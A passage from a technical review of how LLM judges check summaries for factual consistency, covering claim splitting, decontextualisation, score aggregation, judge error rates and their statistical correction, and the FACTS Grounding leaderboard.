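Splitting too little can also cause errors. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that checkers sometimes passed a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

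### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark built from errors like the misplaced "after". In its example, Mike hits Amy, the couple break up, and Amy later goes to the movies with John. The misleading version includes only true events but puts the movies first, which suggests that her outing provoked the violence.

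They started with 1,303 correct summaries of books and television episodes. The sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. GPT-4o-mini then made four misleading versions of each summary:

1. It split the summary into events in chronological order.
2. A program shuffled the events. It controlled the difficulty through the share of event pairs that ended up in the wrong order, from 80–90% in the easiest version to 5–15% in the hardest.
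3. GPT-4o-mini wrote the new account one event at a time, with an instruction that each event happened after everything already written. Given the whole shuffled list at once, it often failed to keep the false order.

Annotators examined 200 of these accounts. At every difficulty level, at least 96% had a changed meaning, at least 98% kept the original events intact, and at least 94% read smoothly.

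Zheng and colleagues scored evaluators by the area under the ROC curve (AUC-ROC), where 50 is equivalent to random guessing and 100 means the evaluator scored every correct summary above every misleading one.

| Evaluator | What it judges | Easiest | Hardest | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | Separate claims | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | Separate sentences | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
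| Llama 3.3 70B | Whole text | 61.1 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | Claims and event order | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore does no better than chance at telling a correct summary from its misleading version because both produce nearly the same list of claims. The list doesn't preserve the order of the claims in the text, so even a perfect verifier couldn't recover it.

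The whole-text judges could see the order of events but still averaged below 65. To use that order, a judge has to work it out from thousands of words of fiction or dialogue, then compare it with a summary in which every event looks familiar. The smallest models gave high scores to correct and misleading versions alike. Performance rose with size in the Qwen3 family, from 50.9 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 63.5 for the 32-billion one. Zheng and colleagues tested no frontier models, but this trend suggests that one would probably do better than any of the judges they tested.

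They also had GPT-4o-mini retell the summaries using devices such as flashbacks, without changing the meaning. The evaluators' scores hardly changed, and they took this as a sign of robustness. But the scores of an evaluator that ignores the order of events would also hardly change.

DoveScore, their own method, puts the order back. It sorts claims into events and descriptions, checks each against the source, and then lists the correct events twice, once in the order the source gives and once in the order the text gives. If *α* is the share of claims that are events, the score is

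DoveScore = α × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions supported).

The order score is one minus the share of event pairs on which the two lists disagree. When the splitter drops "after", six bridge claims remain: four events (the approval, the withdrawal, the closure and Ahmed's vote) and two descriptions (Bristol and the cost). Three of the events and one of the descriptions are supported. The article puts the approval and the vote before the withdrawal, but the summary puts them after it, so two of the three pairs of supported events are reversed and the order score is 1/3. The result is 4/6 × 3/4 × 1/3 + 2/6 × 1/2 = 0.33, half the 0.67 the same claims get without the order check.

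On MontageLie, DoveScore beat FActScore by 14.8 points with the same underlying model, and the best sentence-based method by 8.6. It beat asking GPT-4o-mini about the whole text by only one point, and did slightly worse than that on the hardest versions. Those versions reverse so few pairs that the order score falls by only about 0.1, and a few sorting mistakes could lower the score of a correct summary by as much. The method also checks only order, so the link between two claims is still lost if the splitter drops "because" or "despite".

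### How often splitters go wrong

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, compared four splitting methods, including their own, Claimify, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. They measured how many of the extracted claims followed from the answer, and how many of the answer's checkable details appeared in the claims.

| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details covered |
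|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |

GPT-4o both split the text into claims and graded them. The researchers labelled 80 claims themselves, and for five of them they disagreed with GPT-4o's verdict on whether the claim followed.

DnD covers the most, but about 3,000 of its claims assert things the answers didn't say. A judge that flags one of these counts the splitter's mistake as an error in the answer. VeriScore rarely adds a claim but leaves out 44% of the checkable details. If errors are spread evenly over the details, a judge that catches 80% of unsupported claims will catch only 45% of the errors (0.56 × 0.80) in a text split by VeriScore, compared with 70% in one split by Claimify.

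Claimify also skips any sentence whose meaning it can't determine from the context, even if parts of the sentence are clear. With GPT-4o, it skipped 3.2% of sentences for this reason. This keeps those sentences from being wrongly flagged as errors, but any errors they do contain are missed.

Splitting text into claims is still difficult for newer models. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), the best setup used Gemini 3 Pro and reached an F1 of 81.8 against claims that people had written for 635 sentences. Some of the shortfall may be harmless, since two people can split the same sentence differently and both be right.

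Revising the claims before verifying them can help a lot. Hu and colleagues had a model look for their four kinds of error in the claims and fix them. On ChatGPT answers to general-knowledge questions, this raised a GPT-4o-mini checker's balanced accuracy from 57.9 to 67.0 when FActScore split the answers. The gain was one point with VeriScore, which makes fewer and larger claims.

### How much context a claim should carry

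A claim can be so short that it no longer identifies its subject, and evidence about something else can then seem to support it. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a generated biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. On its own, the claim "Ann Jansson won a medal" could pass on evidence about another person of the same name.

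The usual remedy is decontextualisation, rewriting each claim so that it makes sense alone. Gunjal and Durrett tested three ways of doing this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on evidence about the right person. Rewriting raised accuracy from 68.7% to between 73.4% and 76.2%. On unsupported claims, accuracy rose from 22.4% to between 31.9% and 38.8%, so most verdicts on those claims were still incorrect.

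Adding context to a claim can make an error harder to locate. In an example from Gunjal and Durrett, "The album was released in 2018" becomes "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". If the source confirms the date but doesn't call the album a compilation, the rewritten claim fails and the date looks wrong. They found that, depending on the rewriting method, between 1.7% and 9.6% of claims gained unnecessary details that could hide an error's location in this way.

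Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze point out in *DnDScore* that splitting and rewriting work against each other, because splitting isolates a piece of information and rewriting puts information back. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into a claim for each state, and that splitting could continue down to "California exists".

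In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to avoid choosing between splitting a sentence finely and keeping it whole. They keep a core claim together with its qualifiers and score each part. Their example is a sentence giving France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. Splitting it too finely separates the population figure from its date and exclusion, while scoring it as a whole means that one wrong year fails the entire sentence. TriQua treats the figure as the core and the date and exclusion as qualifiers, and the judge marks which part is wrong.

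TriQua's scheme allows qualifiers for sequence and cause, so it can represent "after the contractor withdrew". The approval and its date would pass and the sequence would fail, giving that claim a score of 2/3. But TriQua's improvement was small on 157 biographies. With the largest Qwen3.5 model as judge, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore and 0.085 for a method that uses only short subject-relation-object triples.

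When the judge already has the right source, rewriting claims to stand alone may add nothing. *MiniCheck* tested this rewriting on seven datasets from LLM-AggreFact in which sentences depend on their context. GPT-4 did the rewriting and changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. Its average score as a judge stayed the same, and the largest MiniCheck model lost 0.6 points. If an article mentions only one Ahmed and one vote, a judge can work out what "Ahmed voted against it" means. Gunjal and Durrett's biographies were hard because the evidence covered several people with the same name. The MiniCheck researchers still expect rewriting to matter when a system has to search for its evidence, because searching for a word like "it" returns nothing useful.

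### When splitting pays

*MiniCheck* also tested the effect of splitting. A model divided each claim into smaller ones, and the original claim passed only if all of them did. GPT-4's score rose by 0.3 points. The largest MiniCheck model's score fell by 1.4, which makes sense because it had been trained to check several facts at once. Among the older checkers, AlignScore gained 1.1 points and another lost 3.3. The researchers concluded that splitting single sentences wasn't worth the extra work, except to show which part of a sentence is wrong.

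Hu and colleagues varied the checker, the splitter and the length of the text. The figures show balanced accuracy. "MiniCheck" refers to the later 7-billion-parameter model, and "WiCE method" refers to the splitter from the WiCE dataset.

| Text | Checker | Whole | VeriScore | WiCE method | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia sentences | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
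| The same with preceding sentences added | MiniCheck | 55.5 | 55.6 | 56.5 | 55.9 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |
| ChatGPT answers cut into single claims | MiniCheck | 62.9 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 59.8 |

On single sentences, splitting tended to help the weak checker and hurt the strong one. On longer texts, it helped MiniCheck a little. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the checker and the length of the text, but in some of their results the choice of splitter matters at least as much. GPT-4o-mini gained two points with VeriScore, which split the answers into 5.1 claims on average, and lost more than seven with FActScore, which split the same answers into 8.7. The lengthened sentences are also weak evidence, because they kept their original labels even though the added sentences could contain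 errors.

A more controlled test used 3,000 passages of one to nine sentences, which GPT-4o divided into a fixed number of claims. For one-sentence passages, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 with no splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For six-sentence passages, it rose from 0.68 to 0.79 with two claims, then fell back to 0.68 with nine.

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade. Let *A*(whole) be the checker's accuracy on the whole text, *A*(small) its accuracy on a small claim, and *E* the chance that splitting spoils the result. With a supplied source, so that no search can go wrong, their formula reduces to

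gain = A(small) × (1 − E) − A(whole).

Splitting helps only if *E* is less than 1 − A(whole)/A(small). If a weak checker is right on 60% of whole texts and 80% of small claims, *E* must be below 25%. For a strong checker that is right on 85% of whole texts and 90% of small claims, *E* must be below about 6%. Hu and colleagues didn't measure *E*, and their checkers searched Wikipedia or Google separately for each claim, so their results probably overstate how much splitting harms a judge that has a fixed source.

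The evidence the judge reads with each claim also matters. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, had annotators mark the relevant evidence for each part of 399 rumours from Twitter. Splitting the rumours improved Qwen3-14B's verdicts when each part came with its own evidence, but didn't help and often did harm when the prompt repeated all the evidence after every part. Some of the benefit must come from the annotators having already found the relevant evidence. Still, many claim-by-claim judges give the whole source with every claim, which is the less helpful arrangement.

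These results are consistent with the gains from yes/no questions, because a checklist splits the judgement into questions but still shows the judge the whole text. A judge can answer "Are the events in the right order?" when it sees the whole bridge summary, but not when it sees only the claim "The contractor withdrew".

Other successful methods show the model the whole text. In *DCR-Consistency*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 a whole summary and its article and had it examine the summary sentence by sentence. They report clear gains over G-Eval on SummEval. Splitting at sentences also keeps "after" with both events it connects.

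Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had recent judges list an answer's claims and give a verdict on the answer in a single prompt, checking it against a reference answer instead of a source document. On answers that repeated common misconceptions, and so contradicted the reference, judges were at least as accurate when they listed the claims as when they judged the answer whole. The gain ranged from 0.5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 3.3 for Gemini Flash Lite and was statistically clear for two of the four judges.

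On a second dataset, listing the answer's claims lowered accuracy by 7 to 16 points. The judge there had to notice that half of a correct answer was missing, and a list of what the answer contains doesn't help with that. Listing the reference's claims and looking for each in the answer worked far better, with accuracy of up to 97.5%. Factual consistency doesn't require completeness, so the result for misconceptions is more relevant here.

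When the text is short and the judge is strong, the evidence favours checking whole sentences or asking specific questions about the whole text. Finer splitting makes more sense when the checker is weak, the answer is long, or an editor needs to know which detail failed.

### The number of checks

Splitting a text into small claims requires many checks. *MiniCheck* gives the example of FActScore's biographies, which are 110 to 150 words long but contain 26 to 41 claims each. Checking every claim in one biography takes 26 to 41 checks against a single source, and 130 to 205 against five documents.

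The number of claims depends on the splitter as well as the text. *Averaging Bias* (2026) used FActScore's prompt on two sets of summaries and got 4.7 and 5.0 claims per sentence, more than the two to four that *MiniCheck* usually found with a different prompt. Gunjal and Durrett cite a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 33 depending on the method.

In *MiniCheck*'s tests, splitting raised GPT-4's bill for the benchmark from $107 to $212 for the gain of 0.3 points, and rewriting the claims raised it to $161 for no gain. Long sources increase the cost further, because a judge that rereads a 4,200-word source for each of 30 claims reads 126,000 words. Handling all the claims in one prompt avoids most of this cost. In Zhang's comparison, listing the claims used 16–19% more tokens than judging the whole answer on the dataset with incomplete answers,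 and slightly fewer on the misconceptions dataset.

Checking more claims also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, a biography with 26 claims and no errors has a 74% chance of getting at least one flag. With 41 claims, the chance is 88%.

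## From claim verdicts to a score for the text

Checking claims one at a time produces a list of verdicts, but editors and people who run leaderboards usually need one result for the whole text. FActScore scores a text by the share of its claims that are supported, which gives the bridge summary 4/7, or 0.57. A stricter rule fails any text with an unsupported claim, including the bridge summary.

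The two rules can disagree. A 50-claim medical summary with one wrong dose scores 0.98 for its share of supported claims but fails the strict rule. For a patient, the strict result is more useful. The share makes more sense for comparing systems over many texts, because the strict rule penalises length. If 3% of a model's claims are unsupported and its errors are independent, 14% of its five-claim texts and 46% of its 20-claim texts contain an error, even though the error rate per claim is the same.

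### HallDetect's geometric mean

HallDetect, which Oukelmoun and colleagues built on an entailment model, combines a graded score with a strict cut-off. Each claim's score is the strongest support it gets from any piece of the source minus the strongest contradiction from any piece. The pieces are the whole source and the groups of sentences made by dividing it into 2, 4, 8 and 16, for a maximum of 31. The bridge article has only four sentences, so it yields seven pieces: the whole article, two halves and four single sentences. The sentence about the lane is enough to expose the closure error. The error in the order of events is harder to detect, because only the whole article contains both the approval and the withdrawal.

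These invented probabilities show how three of the claims might score:

| Claim | Best support | Best contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed voted against the repair | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| The bridge will close for six weeks | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.70 |
| The council is Bristol's | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

HallDetect then takes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* claim scores. A text passes if the result is above 0.5. If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect sets the mean to zero and the text fails. The closure claim alone is therefore enough to make the bridge summary fail.

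The score for "Bristol" is so close to zero that a tiny change in the probabilities can change its sign, which exposes a weakness in this rule. Suppose "Bristol" were the only error, at 0.05, and every other claim scored 0.90. A four-claim summary would have a mean of 0.44 and fail, but a seven-claim summary would have a mean of 0.60 and pass. At −0.05, both would fail. So a summary with an unsupported addition could sometimes pass HallDetect if the writer included more supported claims.

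On the CNN part of QAGS, HallDetect flagged 96–100% of the faulty summaries, but 36–42% of its flags were wrong. The same entailment model, given the whole article and summary at once, flagged only 52% of the faulty summaries, and 17% of its flags were wrong. HallDetect had the better F1, 0.73 to 0.77 against 0.64, but a judge that flags everything also does well on F1 when errors are common. The published figures imply that flagging every summary would have given an F1 of at most about 0.70.

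HallDetect beat the methods it was compared with on three of four benchmarks. On one of those three, a set of dialogue summaries, almost four in five of its flags were still wrong. On the fourth, which used biomedical questions, simpler methods sometimes matched or beat it. The LLMs in the comparison had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, each compressed to four bits, so we can't tell from the results how HallDetect compares with a strong judge. Oukelmoun and colleagues also didn't test it against MiniCheck. They didn't try another way of combining the same claim scores either, so the geometric mean may have contributed little to the result.

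### How small error rates add up

We should expect high recall and many false alarms when a strict rule relies on an imperfect judge. If a text has *n* claims, all supported, and the judge's specificity is *s*, the text gets no false flags with probability *s*ⁿ, assuming independent errors.

| Specificity per claim | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims | 40 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 44% | 20% | 4% | 0.2% |
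| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

The LLM judges tested on LLM-AggreFact typically have a specificity of 0.85. At that level, only 4% of fully supported 20-claim texts would pass the strict rule. For 90% of them to pass, specificity would need to be about 0.995.

Now suppose one of the 20 claims is unsupported and the judge has a recall of 0.72. The text fails 99% of the time, but this overstates how well the judge detects the error. It misses the unsupported claim 28% of the time and flags at least one supported claim 95% of the time. An editor would typically see three or four flags, at most one of them correct.

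A judge's errors on the same text are probably not independent, because one misread passage can affect its verdicts on several claims. This concentrates the false flags in fewer texts. If the judge got either all the claims in a text right or all of them wrong, 85% of the clean 20-claim texts would pass, compared with 4% if its errors were independent. The true figure for a given judge should lie between these, and a developer can find it by running the judge on whole texts that people have found to be clean.

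The share of supported claims avoids this collapse but can't be used to detect a single error. With the same judge, a clean 20-claim text would score 0.85 on average, and one with a single unsupported claim would score 0.82. Either text's score typically varies by about 0.08 by chance.

### When errors are rare

A judge's flags are wrong more often when the summariser is good, because fewer of the claims are unsupported. Suppose 3% of 1,000 claims are unsupported and the judge again has a recall of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.85. It catches about 22 of the 30 unsupported claims and wrongly flags about 145 of the 970 supported ones. In total it flags 16.7% of the claims, and only 13% of those flags are correct.

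Anyone who reported the flag rate as the error rate would therefore overstate it more than fivefold. If we know the judge's recall and specificity, we can work backwards. Rearranging Collot and colleagues' formula for the share of claims that a judge flags gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

The corrected rate is (0.167 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.72 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.57, or 3%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges, with a confidence interval that also allows for uncertainty about recall and specificity.

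That uncertainty is large when errors are rare. People could measure a 3% error rate to within one percentage point by labeling about 1,100 randomly chosen claims. To reach the same precision using the formula with this judge, they would need to label about 15,000 claims to estimate its recall and specificity, even if the judge then checked an unlimited number of claims. Most of the uncertainty comes from specificity, because a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate applies to the 97% of claims that are correct.

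Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge is worth using. It implies that recall and specificity would both have to be about 97% at a 3% error rate, but only about 85% at a 50% error rate. When they tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, none was accurate enough to beat using the same labels directly. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. A judge that is poor for estimating the number of errors can still be useful for finding individual ones.

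### Why borrowed error rates mislead

The correction assumes that the judge has the same recall and specificity on the new texts as on the labelled ones. Suppose its specificity was 0.85 on news summaries but is 0.82 on the new texts, perhaps because they paraphrase more. If 3% of the claims in the new texts are unsupported, the judge flags 19.6% of all claims, and the formula returns an error rate of 8.1%, about five points too high. If the specificity is 0.88 instead, the formula returns −2.1%, which is about five points too low and impossible as an error rate.

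Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used two LLM judges to grade Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology exam questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The judges' recall plus specificity minus one was 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's.

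| Judge | True lead of Gemma | Lead from raw verdicts | After correction with shared error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |

Both judges put the wrong model ahead, and the correction made the error larger. The 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader could not have detected the error from them. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but widened the intervals to about 100 points.

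Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, starts with the error rate that people find in a labelled sample of the texts under test. It then adjusts that rate using the difference between the judge's flag rate on all the texts and its flag rate on the sample, with less weight given to a weaker judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that this method had less bias and more efficient confidence intervals than the Rogan–Gladen formula. It also put Gemma ahead in Fiedler's biology test, though by 14 or 15 points instead of 5. In the rare-error example above, the judge's flags would get a weight of only about 0.12, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human labels.

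Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer the older formula because, unlike prediction-powered inference, it stays unbiased when the new texts contain more or fewer errors than the labelled ones, as long as the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. The older formula may work for the same summariser a month later if the summariser has only become more or less accurate. There is little reason to expect the judge's error rates to stay the same for a different summariser, with a different style and different kinds of error, so people should label some of its texts too.

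### Several judges in FACTS Grounding

One way to handle an unreliable judge is to use several. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding leaderboard does this to rank language models by how well they keep to a supplied document. The benchmark has 1,719 requests written by people, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). A response fails if it contains a single unsupported claim. In the first version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every response, and a model's score was the average of the three pass rates.

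Because the strict rule rewards saying little, the judges also check whether a response answers the request. For example, "Wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean, but it has some challenges too" fails as a reply to a request for the key advantages and disadvantages in a report, even though everything in it is supported. This check lowered scores by 1 to 5 points and swapped the ranking of the top two models.

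The choice of judge made a much bigger difference. Judging the same responses from nine models on the public half of the benchmark, Gemini passed 84% on average, Claude 78% and GPT-4o 68%. The top five models were only six points apart in the combined results. Tests against human labels show why the judges differed. GPT-4o caught 68% of the responses with unsupported claims and Gemini caught 44%, but GPT-4o also failed 17% of the good responses, while Gemini failed 5%.

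Jacovi and colleagues used three judges partly because models may favour their own writing. They found that judges rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Those responses could simply have been better, so a fairer test compares a judge's ratings of its own responses with the other judges' ratings of the same responses, after allowing for how lenient each judge is. By that test, the published scores give an average advantage of about two points, with roughly none for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.6 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.5 for GPT-4o. The estimates for Claude and GPT-4o are rough, because they differ by about four points between the public and private halves of the benchmark.

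The 3.23% figure covers only a model's own responses. The same comparison for model families shows no consistent pattern. Claude favoured the two Claude models by about three points, but Gemini and GPT-4o rated their own families slightly lower than the other judges did. Three judges and nine models are too few to rule out a family preference.

Averaging the judges' scores limits the effect of any one judge's preference. If one of three judges adds three points to its own model's pass rate, the combined score rises by only one point. But averaging doesn't correct mistakes that all the judges make, and the combined score separates good responses from bad ones only as well as the judges do on average.

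### The current FACTS judges

The second version, which Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, introduced in December 2025, kept the requests but changed the judges to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They chose the judges and the prompt using 320 responses that people had labelled. The published figures imply these error rates:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught | Grounded responses wrongly failed |
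|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 27% |

Cheng and colleagues selected by macro F1. Both judges were less accurate than one that passes every response, since 79% of the responses were grounded. Their error rates are also much higher than the same kind of model's on single claims. Each response is long and a single unsupported claim fails it, so the judges have many chances both to miss an error and to raise a false alarm.

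On average, the two judges pass 78% of grounded responses and 42% of ungrounded ones. If those rates held for every model, scores would range from about 42, for a model with an unsupported claim in every response, to about 78, for a model with none. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored below that range, at 36.2 and 29.3. The deduction for responses that don't answer the request explains some of this, and chance might too, because only 68 of the labelled responses were ungrounded. The judges probably also catch more of the bad responses from these models, since a response with five unsupported claims is easier to fail than a response with one. If so, error rates from the 320 labelled responses aren't a safe basis for correcting every model's score.

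### Choosing judges for each text

A panel can also give more weight to the judges that are likely to be right about a particular text. LLM Jury-on-Demand, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, developed at the bank Wells Fargo, works in four steps:

1. People score a set of texts, and ten LLM judges score the same texts.
2. For each judge, a small model learns to predict when its score will be close to the human one. It uses features such as the text's length, complexity and topic.
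3. For a new text, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability.
4. It averages their scores, weighted by predicted reliability.

For example, if three judges with predicted reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 score an answer 1, 3 and 3 out of 3, the weighted score is (0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.5 × 3) / 2.0 = 2.1, while the plain average is 2.3.

The method came closest to human scores on whether retrieved passages supported an answer. Its Kendall correlation was 0.68, against 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten. Adding judges can therefore make a panel worse than its best member, especially when some are weak, and this pool included a 3-billion-parameter model. Giving each judge a fixed weight learned from human scores reached 0.65, so most of the improvement over the plain average came from learning which judges to trust in general. Choosing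 them separately for each text added only 0.03.

All of this needs human scores for training, and Li and colleagues found that the system's training carried over only partly to new subject areas. The system also did worse on longer answers, more of which people rated as partly supported. Partial support was harder for judges to recognise than full support or none.

### Leaderboards with small gaps

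These results make a lead of a few points hard to interpret. In the current FACTS Grounding results, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 69.9, GPT-5 69.6 and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0, each with a 95% interval of about plus or minus two points. Sampling 1,719 requests would by itself produce intervals about that wide, so the reported intervals don't seem to account for the judges' mistakes. The first two models are also the judges. If each raised its own pass rate by three points, its combined score would rise by about 1.5, more than its lead over Gemini 3 Pro.

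Changing the judges and prompt can affect a score more than changing the model. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives FACTS Grounding scores of 87.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the new judges and prompt, the scores are 74.2 and 69.9, and Pro's lead grows from 2.5 points to 4.3. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same judges and prompt.

A small gap in scores can also reflect a much larger true difference. If the FACTS judges make mistakes at the same rates on both models' responses, the measured gap is about 36% of the true one, so Pro's 4.3-point lead would mean its true grounded rate is about 12 percentage points higher. But if the judges wrongly fail slightly more of Flash's good responses, perhaps because of how it words them, much of the lead could come from those errors. Readers can't tell from the leaderboard scores which explanation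 is right.

Having people label a sample of responses from each model would help. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's recall and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when these differ between models. Close results still need care. In Fiedler's mathematics test, the two models were 0.3 points apart, and the judge's quality differed between them by no more than the margin of error. Yet the judge's raw verdicts put Qwen about four points ahead, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie.

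## Errors judges make with the source in front of them

A developer needs to know which kinds of mistake a judge makes, because a judge that passes "Bristol" needs a different fix from one that flags details the summary left out.

Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, built a benchmark called FINAL to study these errors. The judge reads a document and a summary and describes each inconsistency in its own words. If the judge only marked "The bridge will close for six weeks" as wrong, a reader couldn't tell whether the mistake was in what closes or for how long. A description such as "According to the article, only one lane will close, not the whole bridge" identifies the mistake.

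The researchers started with 1,650 summaries from DeFacto, a dataset in which people had explained why summaries were inconsistent. They rewrote the explanations so that each described one error. They then used an LLM to suggest errors the original annotators might have missed, and reviewed its suggestions. This raised the number of identified errors from 1,627 to 2,131, and 128 of the 500 summaries originally labelled consistent turned out to contain at least one error. The researchers dropped 181 summaries they couldn't decide on, so the final 1,405 leave out many of the most debatable cases.

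To score a judge, GPT-4o matched its descriptions with the annotators'. These are the F1 scores for three ways of running each judge:

| Judge | Reason, then list the errors | Split into claims and check each | Give a yes/no verdict, then list the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

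The best judge found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real. Splitting the summary into claims did worse on average than checking it whole, but most of that gap comes from Gemini. Without Gemini, the two averages are less than 0.02 apart.

Starting with a yes/no verdict lowered every judge's score because the judges passed too many faulty summaries at that step. The researchers also turned the lists of errors into verdicts, failing any summary with at least one reported error. These verdicts had a higher F1 than the ones the judges gave when asked directly. They raised more false alarms but caught more faulty summaries, and the researchers suggest one possible reason is that a judge reads more thoroughly when it has to find every error. Asking for a list is an easy change for a developer who cares most about recall.

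### True but unsupported claims

Peisakhovsky and colleagues read 150 errors that each of four judges had missed. For all four, the most common kind was a correct fact that the source didn't contain. In their example, an article reports that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary names the asteroid as Ryugu. The name is right, but the article doesn't give it. "Bristol" could be the same kind of error.

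The likely cause is that the judge treats what it learned in training as support. To test this, Peisakhovsky and colleagues turned each missed fact into a question and measured the probability the model assigned to the answer. For most of these facts it was close to 1, so the model had learned them. They then replaced the true facts with similar false ones, such as a different British city for "London", and the judge caught 88.1% of the replacements. The judge would probably have caught some of the claims on any second attempt, because the test used only claims it had already missed once, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a change. The source had no information on either version, so the judge was apparently checking the claims against its own knowledge.

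Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, planted such facts. Their benchmark, FHSumBench, has 1,336 news summaries. About a third are correct, a third have a true addition and a third have a false one. The additions are short descriptions of people and places from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In a summary that mentions a hospital in Belfast, the true addition is "a city of the United Kingdom" and the false one is "a city in America".

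The judge had to sort the summaries into these three groups. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for guessing. Asking it to reason step by step barely changed this score and made it accept more of the true additions as if they were in the article. Qi and colleagues read 30 of GPT-4o's errors from these runs. In 19, it found no problem with the summary, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it assumed the added fact came from the article. In nine, it called a true addition false, and in the other two its reasoning went wrong.

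In the retrieval method that worked best for GPT-4o, the judge first looked for evidence in the article, then identified what was missing and searched a separate knowledge base for it. This corrected 11 of the 19 cases, but GPT-4o's F1 on the whole benchmark rose only to 0.50. Larger models didn't reliably do better either. Qwen2.5's scores rose with size up to 32 billion parameters but not from 32 to 72 billion, perhaps because larger models store more facts that they can confuse with the source's content.

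These scores understate how well judges assess factual consistency, because the three-way task also requires them to decide whether an addition is true. Under the strict rule, a judge that labelled "a city of the United Kingdom" a false addition would still have been right to flag it. Requiring the judge to quote a source sentence for every claim it passes would be a more direct remedy than retrieval, since the judge would have nothing to quote for "Bristol".

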